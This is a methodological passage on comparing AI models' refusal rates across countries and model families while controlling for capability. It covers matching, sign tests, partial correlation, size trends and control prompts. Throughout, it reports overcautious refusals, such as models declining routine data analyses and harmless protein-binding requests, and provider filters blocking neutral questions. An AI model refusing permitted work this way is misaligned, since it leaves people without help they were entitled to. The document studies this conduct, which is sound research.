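Price is a poor substitute for a capability score. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 have almost the same overall score on DISCERN, 75.8 and 75.6, but Sol cost 38 cents per task and Opus $1.34. A researcher who matched Sol with a Chinese model by cost would choose GLM-5.2, which cost 37 cents and scored 67.8. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is much closer to Sol in score, at 73.2, but it cost 65 cents.

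Parameter counts are also a poor guide to capability, and developers of closed models often don't publish them. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) tested 15 models on knowledge and on following instructions. Meta's Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, did better overall than a Mistral model with 12 billion. Of two models with 7 billion parameters, Mistral's answered 29 percent of the knowledge questions correctly and Alibaba's answered 58 percent. The Mistral model was about a year older, so part of that difference probably comes from progress in training.

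### Pairing American and Chinese models

Dementaviciute and colleagues' scores are useful for a worked example because they ran the same two benchmarks on every model. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions exactly. The team converted each result into a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average of the 15 models, and averaged the two:

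C = ½ (z for MMLU-Pro + z for IFEval)

GPT-5.6 Sol got 91.7 percent on MMLU-Pro, where the average was 68.1 and the standard deviation 19.5, so its z-score is (91.7 − 68.1) / 19.5 = 1.21. The same calculation gives 0.99 for IFEval, and the average of the two is 1.10.

The 15 models include four Chinese and seven American ones. If each American model may be used only once, these are the closest partners for the four Chinese models:

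| Chinese model | C | American partner | C | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.15 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.10 | 0.05 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.76 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.08 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.31 | GPT-OSS-120B | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.63 | Gemma-3-12B | −0.20 | 0.43 |

With a limit of 0.2, only the first and third pairs remain. Raising the limit to 0.5 keeps all four, but the American model is clearly stronger in both of the added pairs, and the American models would lead by 0.19 on average across the four. Without matching, the Chinese models lead by 0.17, so the looser limit would only replace one imbalance with another of about the same size.

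The match between Sol and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is also less certain than a difference of 0.05 suggests. On MMLU-Pro, Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 each answered 275 of 300 questions correctly and DeepSeek answered 272, a gap that chance could easily produce. All three models are near the top of the scale, where few hard questions are left to separate them. Dementaviciute and colleagues ran their persuasion tests with reasoning switched on for Sol and off for DeepSeek, so a refusal study would have to choose one setting and measure capability again under it.

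DISCERN is a harder test, and it suggests a different partner for Sol. It does not include V4.1-Flash, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 13 points below Sol. Kimi K3 is the closest Chinese model, and it is close at all three levels:

| Level | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Checking data | 80.1 | 77.7 |
| Analysing data | 78.9 | 75.4 |
| Proposing hypotheses | 70.0 | 69.1 |

For a study of refusals in biology, Sol and Kimi K3 are the better pair. For everyday requests, Sol and V4.1-Flash are a reasonable choice until a harder general test shows a difference in their capability.

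### How many pairs a study needs

Suppose a study tests all four pairs from the first table, and the Chinese model refuses more in every one. That looks consistent, but if country made no difference, each pair would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Four tosses all land on the same side one time in eight. This calculation is called a sign test, and when all *n* pairs agree, its two-sided p-value is:

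p = 2 × (½)ⁿ

A study that compares refusal rates within pairs of models matched on capability needs at least six pairs to get a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05 on a two-sided sign test. If every pair differs in the same direction, four pairs give p = 0.125, five give 0.063 and six give 0.031. If one pair goes the other way, the study needs at least nine pairs, and if two do, it needs at least twelve.

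The sign test ignores the size of each gap. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test uses it, but with four pairs it can't produce a p-value below 0.125 either. A paired t-test can, but only by assuming that the gaps follow a bell curve, and four values are too few to check that. As in *RefusalBench*, more prompts would not help because they add no models to the comparison.

The pairs should also be independent, but those in the table are not entirely independent. OpenAI made two of the American models and Alibaba made two of the Chinese ones. If Alibaba follows one refusal policy for all its models, its two pairs provide less evidence than pairs from two separate companies. A study with so few pairs should report each gap separately and avoid general claims about the two countries.

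### Keeping the test conditions equal

Matching two models on capability achieves little if the tester accesses them by different routes. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) put questions about companies' finances to models from several countries. Kimi K2.6 refused 20 of them as "high risk" when accessed through Moonshot's own interface. Eight were about the Chinese liquor maker Kweichow Moutai, which also set off DeepSeek's filter, and six were about Nintendo, whose annual report contains nothing politically sensitive. Kimi answered all 20 when the researchers sent them through another company's proxy, which passed them on to Moonshot's servers.

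No model from outside China refused any of the questions, so a study that reached Kimi through the proxy would find no difference between Kimi and those models, while one that used Moonshot's interface would find some over-refusal. Testing both models in a pair through their developers' own services is usually fairer, because closed American models are often unavailable without the developer's filters.

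How a model is accessed may explain only part of its refusals. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes research on DeepSeek's R1 in which behaviour resembling censorship carried over to smaller models trained on R1's answers. Training on those answers would not copy a filter on DeepSeek's servers, so some of the behaviour must come from R1's own training.

Researchers can rarely build a matched panel from published studies, because the studies omit too many details about how models were tested. In Gringras and Salahshoor's audit, only 18.4 percent of the papers with full text available gave the test date. Among the full-text papers on reasoning models, 21.2 percent stated whether reasoning was on or off.

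### Balancing group averages

Researchers who cannot find close pairs can instead choose two groups with similar average capability. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 American and 12 Chinese models. It studied requests for help in gaining power or taking it from someone else, such as getting a promotion that would displace the user's boss. It measured capability and refusal through the same services and with the same settings, including reasoning switched off. The two groups averaged 58.2 and 60.4 percent on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, while individual models ranged from 46.5 to 77.4 percent.

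The Chinese models' odds of refusing a power-related request were 2.32 times as high as the American models', but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.067). At that ratio, if one model refused 10 percent of requests, the other would refuse about 20 percent. The p-value implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.94 to 5.7, so the results are compatible with either no difference between the countries or a very large one. The estimate is this uncertain even with 24 models because their average refusal rates on these requests varied widely, from 1.0 to 35.1 percent.

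The country gap was larger on power-related requests than on other requests that models tend to refuse (p = 0.017). A general difference in capability between the groups would not easily explain this, since both comparisons used the same models.

Matching two groups of models on average capability is less reliable than pairing models of similar capability. One country's group could have 12 middling models and the other's six strong and six weak ones, with the same average. If only the strong models have extra safeguards, the second group would refuse more even if both countries followed the same policy. A study that matches averages should therefore also publish the spread of capability within each group.

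Studies that use prompts in languages other than English should also measure capability in those languages, because English benchmarks might not reveal that a model performs poorly in them. When Martorell and colleagues tested their requests in eight languages, two of the 24 models produced unusable answers in Swahili, so the researchers left both out of the language comparison.

### Repeating a study with stronger models

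Some researchers check for a capability effect by replacing the weaker models in their panel. Cheng-Hsun Tseng gave 200 Traditional Chinese prompts about politically sensitive Taiwanese subjects to one model from each of five companies. The American models, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and xAI's Grok 4 Fast, were lower-cost ones. The Chinese models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, were large general-purpose models. The panel therefore reversed the usual imbalance by comparing small American models with large Chinese ones.

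Tseng labelled all 1,000 responses by hand as hard refusals, soft refusals, answers to the question, or requests blocked by the interface, and reported four findings:

- The two Chinese companies differed from each other more than any other pair did, while DeepSeek's overall mix of responses was statistically indistinguishable from the American companies'.
- Moonshot's interface blocked 7 percent of the prompts, including 4 of 50 neutral factual questions about Taiwan's state institutions.
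- DeepSeek answered only 10.3 percent of the questions about sovereignty, but behaved like the Western models on other subjects.
- The companies fell into groups according to how readily hard refusals gave way to soft ones.

Tseng then repeated 40 of the prompts after upgrading the OpenAI, Google and xAI models to flagship models described as "capability-matched". Tseng reported that the four findings stayed qualitatively the same, and concluded that differences in model scale had not produced them.

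Forty prompts can rule out only a large change. The sign test can also compare a company's small model with its flagship, using only the prompts that one refuses and the other answers. The two models would have to differ on at least six prompts, all in the same direction, to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. The flagship could therefore refuse five more of the 40 prompts than the small model, a difference of 12.5 percentage points, without reaching that threshold.

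The narrower findings rest on even fewer prompts. DeepSeek's 10.3 percent is consistent with 4 of 39 answers to sovereignty questions. If the 40 prompts kept the original mix, about eight were on sovereignty and ten were neutral. A filter that blocks 8 percent of neutral questions would have about a 43 percent chance of blocking none of those ten. The finding about Moonshot's filter does not depend on the American models, so replacing them can't test it.

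The new models may also not match the Chinese ones in capability, even though they are called flagships. An American flagship may be well ahead of DeepSeek V3.2, in which case the rerun replaced models that were too weak with models that were too strong. The rerun can still be useful, because if DeepSeek answers far fewer sovereignty questions than both weaker and stronger American models, it would probably also answer fewer than equally capable ones. This assumes that refusal rates do not rise or fall sharply at the capability levels in between, which is plausible for questions about Taiwan because danger thresholds do not cover them.

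Tseng's main conclusions are therefore probably right about the large differences, such as DeepSeek's behaviour on sovereignty, but the rerun is too small to show that capability has no effect on the other differences. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared ten models and found that the average difference in political refusals between American and Chinese models clearly depended on which models they included. They also point out that a model's country of origin is confounded with its training data, architecture and alignment choices, so matching on capability cannot isolate the effect of a country's laws.

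### When refusals lower the capability score

Matching becomes circular if the capability test counts refusals as wrong answers, because a strict model then looks weak and gets a weaker partner. This error can be large. In DISCERN, Claude Fable 5 answered 108 of the 181 tasks on the first two levels and 2 of the 22 tasks that asked for hypotheses. The tasks were routine analyses of public datasets. The other eight models all got perfect scores on four of the tasks that Fable refused. The test procedure stopped sending related tasks after a refusal, so some of the missing answers are not observed refusals.

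Huang and colleagues gave Fable no overall score, since the result depends so heavily on how missing answers count:

| Level | Tasks answered | Score on answered tasks | Approximate score with missing tasks as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking data | 63.3% | 83.3 | 53 |
| Analysing data | 56.9% | 83.8 | 48 |
| Proposing hypotheses | 9.1% | 76.1 | 7 |

The last column is the product of the two before it, so it ignores how the benchmark weights different fields. On the tasks it answered, Fable has the highest analysis score of any model tested. When missing tasks are scored as zero, it falls below every model except GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025.

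The overall score would fall further. DISCERN takes the geometric mean of the three levels within each of its eight fields, so a zero on any level makes the field's score zero. Fable answered only two hypothesis tasks, so at least six fields would score zero and its overall score could not exceed 25, compared with 39.8 for GPT-4.1. A study that matched models on overall score would pair Fable, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with a model weaker than GPT-4.1, and then report that Anthropic's models refuse more than equally capable rivals.

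Leaving out the tasks that Fable refused is better for matching, unless they were mainly the hardest ones. Huang and colleagues tested this by rating each task's difficulty from 0 to 1, based on the other models' results. The tasks that Fable refused averaged 0.309 and those it answered 0.262, a small difference that could be chance (p = 0.47). However, refusals varied by type of task. Fable refused all ten data-checking tasks on proteins, which were easy for the other models, and answered every task in a much harder group on linking genes to disease.

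The team also calculated a combined score of 74.9, using Claude Opus 5's result for every task that Fable did not answer. This score estimates the performance a customer would get from a service that passes refused requests to another model. It is unsuitable for matching because 20 of the 22 hypothesis results came from Opus.

Scoring a refusal as zero is reasonable for a buyer, who gets nothing useful from it. To match models on ability, a researcher should instead score both models in a pair only on the tasks that both attempted, and report how many tasks that leaves. Researchers can also measure capability with the safeguards relaxed. Huang and colleagues have applied to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved research organisations access under different safeguards.

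Refusals distort capability scores more on subject-specific tests than on general ones, because models refuse most on dangerous subjects. The test that best fits a set of biology prompts may therefore give the most distorted scores. A second round of matching on a general index is a good way to detect this. If Fable's partner changes from a frontier model to a much weaker one when the study switches to the biology test, refusals are probably the reason.

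The same choice affects tests of persuasion. Dementaviciute and colleagues compared nine such tests, including one that asks a model to write a paragraph supporting a false claim. GPT-5.6 Sol scored low because it corrected the claim in 64 percent of its paragraphs. When it did argue for the claim, it succeeded 91 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the median model, so its low score reflected unwillingness to mislead rather than a lack of skill.

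### Adjusting for capability instead

The main alternative to matching is statistical adjustment, which keeps every model in the panel and estimates how much of the difference in refusal is correlated with capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues popularised this kind of check for AI safety in *Safetywashing* (2024), which asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general capability. They reduced each model's results on many capability benchmarks to one score, using the first principal component, the weighted combination of results that captures most of the variation between models. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark correlated with that score. Many correlated closely, so a developer could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety.

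Dementaviciute and colleagues applied the same idea to persuasion, using their simpler score C. In one of their tests, more capable models more often declined to support false claims, either directly or by correcting them, with a rank correlation of 0.76 between capability and refusal. Capability could therefore easily confound a comparison between countries on this task.

Partial correlation estimates the relationship between two variables after removing what a third can predict of each. For refusal rate R, country G (1 for American models and 0 for Chinese ones) and capability C, the formula is:

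r(RG, given C) = [r(RG) − r(RC) × r(GC)] / √{[1 − r(RC)²] × [1 − r(GC)²]}

Here r(RG) is the ordinary correlation between refusal and country, and the other terms follow the same pattern. Suppose that American models refuse more, with a correlation of 0.40, and that capability correlates at 0.60 with refusal and 0.50 with being American. The partial correlation is then (0.40 − 0.30) / √(0.64 × 0.75) = 0.14, so most of the apparent country effect is associated with capability.

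Adjustment can also reveal a relationship that capability had hidden. Dementaviciute and colleagues compared how the false-claim test and a test of persuading someone to eat less meat ranked the 15 models. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.11, as if they had almost nothing in common. But the first had a correlation of −0.57 with capability, because strong models declined the task, and the second had one of 0.63. Putting these numbers into the formula gives:

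[−0.11 − (−0.57 × 0.63)] / √(0.675 × 0.603) = 0.39

At equal capability, then, models that did well on one test tended to do well on the other.

With so few models, adjusting for any third variable, even a meaningless one, will change the correlations somewhat. The team therefore repeated its calculations with 2,000 random orderings of the models in place of C. Adjusting for capability lowered the average correlation between the eight most reliable tests from 0.252 to 0.152, a larger drop than nearly all the random orderings produced (p = 0.01). A refusal study can likewise test whether adjusting for capability changes the country gap more than adjusting for random orderings does.

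Adjusting for capability still requires a large panel. With 15 models, a random ranking will often have a correlation as large as 0.4 with any other ranking, and one time in 20 the correlation will be above 0.52 or below -0.52. The method also assumes that refusal changes steadily with capability, so it would work badly if refusal jumped suddenly at a danger threshold. It can only adjust for the capability that the chosen benchmarks measure, and if those benchmarks count refusals as wrong answers, the adjustment is circular in the same way as matching.

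Matching is the better choice when close pairs exist, because readers can see which models were compared and judge whether they are similar. When there are too few pairs, as with the 15 models here, adjustment at least uses all the data. If the two methods give different results, the most likely reasons are that some models had no close match or that the adjustment smoothed over a jump in refusals. Plotting refusal against capability for each country should show which.

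## Comparing larger and smaller models of one family

Researchers can compare models within one family instead of matching models from different developers. The developer stays the same while capability varies, either between larger and smaller models or between successive versions. This shows how refusal changes with capability at one company, and it might also help correct comparisons between companies. For example, if a developer's small models refuse 10 percentage points less often than its large ones, size could explain part of the gap between its flagship and a rival's small model.

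Models in a family have more in common than the company's name. The same company decides what they should refuse, and it typically trains them on similar data with a similar recipe. But other things may still differ:

- The developer may use distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's answers. The small model can pick up the wording of refusals without learning when to refuse.
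- The developer may put more safety training into its flagship than into a cheap model.
- The models may come out months apart, with a change of policy in between.
- The larger model may have extra filters because it passed a danger threshold.

*When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* compares DeepSeek's R1 with a distilled model, which has 32 billion parameters and was trained on R1's answers. R1 refused 85 percent of harmful prompts and the distilled model refused 65 percent, while both refused 8 percent of harmless prompts. Distillation may not be the only cause of the difference, because the smaller model is about a twentieth of R1's size and DeepSeek built it on one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

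Researchers can remove most of these differences by doing the safety training themselves. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports an experiment with the same training settings for models from 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. The smallest and largest models both refused harmless requests more often when the answers they were trained on included an explicit refusal. Both refused least often when the answers only explained what was wrong with the request. But customers use models that developers have trained, and developers may not train every size the same way.

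### A simple formula for size and refusal

The simplest description of a family is a straight line:

refusal rate = a + b × log₁₀(size)

Size is the number of parameters in billions. The family constant, a, reflects what the models share, such as the developer's policy. The slope, b, is the change in the refusal rate when size grows tenfold.

Suppose developer A's 7-billion-parameter model refuses 30 percent of a set of harmless prompts and its 70-billion-parameter model refuses 20 percent, a slope of −10 points per tenfold increase in parameters. Developer B's only model has 700 billion parameters and refuses 12 percent, 8 points less than A's larger model. But extending A's line to 700 billion parameters gives a refusal rate of 10 percent, so at equal size B would refuse 2 points more than A.

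This correction assumes that A's line continues to a size at which A has no model, although safeguards at a danger threshold could break the trend. The researcher could instead estimate how a smaller model from B would behave, but that requires B's slope, which a single model cannot provide. With A's slope, a 70-billion model from B would refuse 22 percent, 2 points more than A's. With a slope of +10, it would refuse 2 percent, 18 points less than A's. In general, the gap between two families is:

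gap = (a_A − a_B) + (b_A − b_B) × log₁₀(size)

The gap is the same at every size only if the two slopes are equal. Otherwise, one developer's models can refuse more than the other's at one size and less at another.

Extending a straight-line trend to larger models can predict impossible refusal rates, as Meta's older Llama 2 family shows. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) asked six chat models 414 survey questions about public issues, ten times each with the answer options in a different order. Llama 2 refused more than 50 percent of the time at 7 billion parameters and less than 10 percent at 70 billion. The refusal rate therefore fell by more than 40 points with a tenfold increase in parameters, and a straight line with that slope would predict a rate below −30 percent at 700 billion.

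Statisticians avoid impossible results like this by fitting the line to the logarithm of the odds. Llama 2's odds of refusal fell at least ninefold, from more than 1 to less than 1/9. Another ninefold fall would bring the refusal rate to about 1 percent, which is possible, but the estimate is still an extrapolation.

Size is only a stand-in for capability, but it works fairly well within Llama 2. Scores on MMLU, a general test of knowledge, rose from 41.0 to 47.6 to 55.6 percent across the family's three sizes. Refusals lowered the smallest model's score, though, because it refused every question in the section on moral scenarios. For closed models of unpublished size, researchers have to compare product tiers instead.

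### Questions about opinions, politics and facts

How refusal rates change with model size depends on the prompts, even within one family. On OR-Bench's full set of harmless prompts, the largest Llama 2 model refused only slightly less often than the smaller two, a much smaller drop than on the survey questions. The survey's format may explain part of the difference. Wang and colleagues told the models to choose one of the listed options and found that stricter instructions about the format generally reduced refusals. Larger models may follow such instructions better.

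Yadav, Ortu and colleagues concluded in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) that the number of parameters has no effect on how often models refuse politically sensitive prompts. They gave seven models 3,600 prompts. Half came from tweets that X had removed or withheld, and half came from topics that are sensitive in China, adapted to several other countries.

| Model | Prompts refused completely |
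|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 21.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 38.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 25.8% |
| GPT-4o | 37.4% |

Size and refusal look unrelated across the whole panel. For the six models with a published size, the rank correlation is −0.12 or 0.12, depending on whether all of Mixtral's parameters are counted or only those it uses at a time. But the models come from six developers, and differences between families can hide a relationship between size and refusal within each family. The paper's main example is that OLMo 7B refuses much less than Llama 3.1 8B. This shows that developers matter, but the two models are too close in size to test whether size matters too.

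Meta is the only developer in the comparison with models of different published sizes. Its 70-billion-parameter model had a refusal rate 30.6 points lower than its 8-billion-parameter model. Size may not account for the whole drop, because the smaller model is Llama 3.1 and the larger one is Llama 3.3. Retraining can also change refusal at a fixed size. DeepSeek's entry is a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek trained further, and its refusal rate was about 7 points lower than that of Meta's own 70-billion-parameter model.

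Another version of the test only asked whether the model could answer questions about certain topics. Here, failed answers by the smaller Llama model exaggerated the gap in refusal rates. Llama 3.1 8B gave irrelevant or nonsensical responses to 87.1 percent of the prompts. Yadav and colleagues excluded these responses and calculated refusal rates of 26.7 percent for the 8B model and 0.9 percent for Llama 3.3 70B. When all responses are counted, the 8B model refused only 3.45 percent of the time. The paper still names Llama 3.1 as a model that actively applies censorship.

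Refusal rates don't always rise or fall steadily with model size within a family. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) measured how often models wrongly refuse simple tasks, such as judging whether a text is offensive, when the prompt assigns them a persona. Among the Llama models, the medium-sized Llama 2, with 13 billion parameters, had the highest rate, refusing the offensiveness task 87.4 percent of the time. Gemma 2's medium-sized model also stood out, at 13.2 percent. In the Qwen 1.5 family, the largest model stood out instead, at 17.3 percent. The paper concludes that the choice of model matters more than its scale.

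On factual questions, a larger model may refuse more because it is better at recognising what it does not know. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro appeared to refuse more often when a correct answer was harder to produce, while the smaller Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite never refused to produce an answer. All of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models seemed to adjust their refusals to the difficulty, so someone who estimated the effect of size from Google's models might wrongly expect a similar difference within OpenAI's family. No model refused to check a given answer, so the difference between Google's models also depended on the task.

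### Differences in how models word a refusal

Larger and smaller models may phrase their refusals differently, which can affect how many are counted. Li, Wang and colleagues (*You Shouldn't Have Asked*, 2026) gave 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and recorded features of their refusals, such as apologies, moral criticism and offers of other help. The frequency of these features differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points between the Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and by 8.7 points between the Qwen3 models with 8 billion and 32 billion. The smaller Qwen3 model apologised in 14 percent of its refusals and the larger one in 61 percent.

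A program that counted refusals by looking for apologies would find more from the larger Qwen3 model even if the smaller one refused equally often. The same problem affects comparisons between older and newer models. Li and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90 percent of their refusals, while those from early 2026 did so in at most 4 percent.

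Phrase searches can also overcount refusals. In one run of the tests in *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?*, a keyword search counted 78 percent of GPT-5 Mini's answers to harmless prompts as refusals. With a language-model judge, the rate averaged 3 percent over three runs. Comparisons within a family should therefore use a judge that reads the whole answer, and people should check a sample from each model.

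### Larger and smaller models on harmful requests

Some evidence suggests that models in a family behave alike. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared several sizes and generations of Llama and Qwen on ToxiGen, a set of toxic and harmless statements about social groups. Refusal varied less within families than between them, and the paper suggests that one model can represent its family reasonably well. But the differences between families were not statistically significant (p = 0.07 for over-refusal and 0.14 for compliance with harmful prompts), partly because the study covered so few generations of each family.

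On biology prompts, one model's refusal rate can be a very poor predictor of the rates of other models in its family. *RefusalBench* includes larger and smaller models from three American developers, and its positive control consists of 15 plainly harmful prompts. The table shows how often each model refused.

| Model | Harmless | Middle risk | Dual-use | Plainly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
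| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 15.7% | 42.1% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.0% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 45.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 100% |

In the OpenAI and Google pairs, the larger model refused more at every risk level, the opposite of what Llama 2 did on survey questions. On the plainly harmful prompts, the gap between the larger and smaller models was 89.3 points for OpenAI, 50.7 for Google and zero for Anthropic. Using the average gap of 46.7 points to correct for model size would be nearly right for Google but far off for the other two.

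OpenAI's gap does not come from size alone, because GPT-5.5 also belongs to a newer generation than GPT-5.4 Mini. The gap combines a change of generation with a change of size:

(GPT-5.5 − GPT-5.4) + (GPT-5.4 − GPT-5.4 Mini) = 89.3 points

The benchmark did not include the full-sized GPT-5.4, so either step could account for most of the gap. The phrase search that scored these prompts may also have undercounted GPT-5.4 Mini's refusals. Google's pair gives a cleaner comparison because both models belong to version 3.1.

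Anthropic's pair can't show whether size affects refusal of plainly harmful prompts, because both models refused every time, the highest possible score. A shared filter could also have hidden a difference. A difference could have appeared on the harmless prompts, but the refusal rates there are only one point apart.

Anthropic also has a model smaller than Sonnet, Haiku 4.5, which has lighter safeguards and refused far fewer of BioTIER's hazardous prompts. Size therefore seems to make a large difference to refusal at Anthropic if a study includes Haiku, but no difference if it includes only Opus and Sonnet.

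Older sets of harmless prompts would probably reveal less about the effect of size. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets to a large and a small model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The classic over-refusal sets could barely separate the models any more. Jordan also recorded the model's own refusals separately from requests blocked by a provider's filter, which a family comparison should do if only the larger model has a filter. But these pairs also mix generations, such as Opus 5 with Haiku 4.5.

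### Changes from one version to the next

Capability also varies between successive versions of a model, but developers may change their refusal practices at the same time. Wang and colleagues found that the second version of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model refused more survey questions than the first, probably because of stronger safeguards. In the tests with personas, Gemma 2 also refused more than the first Gemma models. But Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter model refused the offensiveness task 23.5 percent of the time, compared with 87.4 percent for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model.

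Refusal rates can change abruptly between versions of Claude Opus. Opus 4.5 refused 32.9 percent of the harmless prompts in *RefusalBench*, Opus 4.6 refused 33.3 percent and Opus 4.7 refused 76.6 percent. Anthropic does not publish the models' sizes, but size is unlikely to explain the jump. Even if the refusal rate rose 40 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size, Opus 4.7 would have to be about 12 times as large as Opus 4.6.

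The results for individual prompts also suggest a change in policy or filtering. A prompt counts as refused here if a model declined it in most of its five attempts. By this measure, Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered, and it answered none that Opus 4.6 had refused. Of the newly refused prompts, 21 were harmless, including eight that asked for a molecule to bind to a human protein. Both versions refused every dual-use prompt, so the extra refusals lowered Youden's J from 0.667 to 0.234. Greater capability should, if anything, help a model tell harmless requests from dangerous ones.

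The next version, Opus 4.8, appears to have partly reversed the jump. A prediction based only on Opus 4.5 would have been almost exactly right for Opus 4.6 but off by more than 40 points for Opus 4.7.

### Models with and without reasoning

A tighter comparison holds both developer and size fixed. Some developers offer a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, alongside a similar model that answers directly. *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* tested five such pairs on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts in each of three runs. The table lists the reasoning model first in each pair, and the last column gives the reasoning model's J minus the other model's J.

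| Pair | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Difference in J |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 / V3 | 85% / 78% | 14% / 24% | +0.17 |
| QwQ 32B / Qwen 2.5 72B | 78% / 75% | 4% / 3% | +0.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash / 2.0 Flash | 91% / 97% | 39% / 32% | −0.13 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking / Instruct | 89% / 95% | 46% / 31% | −0.22 |
| o4-mini / GPT-4.1 Mini | 96% / 90% | 49% / 7% | −0.36 |

The reasoning model's refusal rate on harmless prompts ranged from 10 percentage points lower than its partner's to 42 points higher. But most of the pairs differ in more than reasoning. QwQ has less than half as many parameters as its partner, the Gemini models belong to different generations, and o4-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini come from separate product lines. DeepSeek's R1 and V3 are the same size but were trained differently. R1's advantage over V3 may also depend on the test settings, because R1's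 refusal rate on harmless prompts rose from 14 to 28 percent when the researchers raised the temperature from 0 to 0.7. They did not repeat that test with V3.

The two Qwen3 models are the best-controlled pair because they have the same size and the same base model. Across the three runs, both received the same 300 harmless prompts. The Thinking model alone refused 73 of these, and the Instruct model alone refused 27. Of the 300 harmful prompts, the Thinking model alone failed to refuse 30, and the Instruct model alone failed to refuse 10. The reasoning model therefore made more mistakes of both kinds. The overall refusal rates, 67 percent for Thinking and 63 percent for Instruct, hardly show this.

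In 103 cases, the Thinking model was wrong and the Instruct model was right. In 79 percent of them, the Thinking model treated the choice between helping and refusing as a real dilemma in its written reasoning, so its mistakes did not usually come from failing to consider safety.

Even this pair may differ in more than reasoning. The paper describes them as one base model with reasoning switched on or off, but lists them as separate models. If Alibaba trained them differently after the shared base, the gap includes the effect of that training. The researchers also allowed reasoning models up to 4,000 tokens per response and the others up to 500. A model that used up its limit while reasoning would have left no finished answer to judge.

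Switching reasoning on and off within one model would avoid the training problem. Li and colleagues did this with four models and found that the wording of refusals changed by an average of only 2.0 percentage points. The largest changes were in particular models, such as Qwen3's 32-billion-parameter model, which gave no explanation in 18 percent of its refusals with reasoning off and 9 percent with it on.

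*When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* instead tested seven reasoning models with an instruction to answer directly, but only o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so. Gemini's J hardly changed, while o4-mini's fell from 0.45 to 0.22. This suggests that reasoning helps o4-mini. If so, something else, such as training, must explain why it scores far below GPT-4.1 Mini, which does not reason. But the instruction itself may have affected the scores, because GPT-5 Nano's J fell by 0.31 even though it kept reasoning.

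The gaps between these pairs may also be smaller in everyday use. The researchers ran another test with 25 harmful prompts and 25 harmless requests from real ChatGPT users. Both o4-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini got a perfect J of 1. Qwen3 Thinking scored 0.92 and Qwen3 Instruct 0.88, a difference that a single answer could produce.

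## Using control prompts to hold the model fixed

Even models from the same family differ in training and filters, so researchers can use control prompts to compare each model with itself before comparing it with others. A control prompt resembles a sensitive prompt in form and difficulty but lacks the feature under study. For a request about a protest in China, the control might be the same request about a protest in France. A model that refuses often in general will refuse many prompts of both kinds, and subtracting its refusal rate on control prompts from its rate on sensitive prompts removes that general tendency.

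To compare model A with model B, the researcher subtracts the control rate from the sensitive rate for each, then takes the difference between the two results:

D = (A sensitive − A control) − (B sensitive − B control)

Economists call this a difference in differences. Suppose A refuses 50 percent of the sensitive prompts and 20 percent of the controls, while B refuses 25 and 5 percent. The raw gap on sensitive prompts is 25 points. The difference between sensitive and control prompts is 30 points for A and 20 for B, so D is 10. The other 15 points of the raw gap also appear on the control prompts, so they reflect how readily each model refuses in general. The same formula works for groups of models, using each group's average rates.

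### When capability still distorts the result

The method assumes that capability changes both refusal rates by the same number of points. If it doesn't, D contains an error:

error = (k_s − k_c) × (capability of A − capability of B)

Here k_s is the change in the refusal rate on sensitive prompts per point of capability, and k_c is the corresponding change on control prompts. The error is zero if k_s and k_c are equal or if the two models are equally capable, so control prompts work best in a capability-matched panel.

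The assumption fails when the sensitive prompts are harder than the controls. Suppose the sensitive prompts ask about little-known dissidents and the controls ask about famous people. Suppose also that each one-point drop in a model's capability test score raises its rate of "I don't know" answers by 2 percentage points for the dissidents and 0.5 points for the famous people. If A scores 10 points below B, D will be 15 percentage points too high, even if neither developer has a policy about dissidents.

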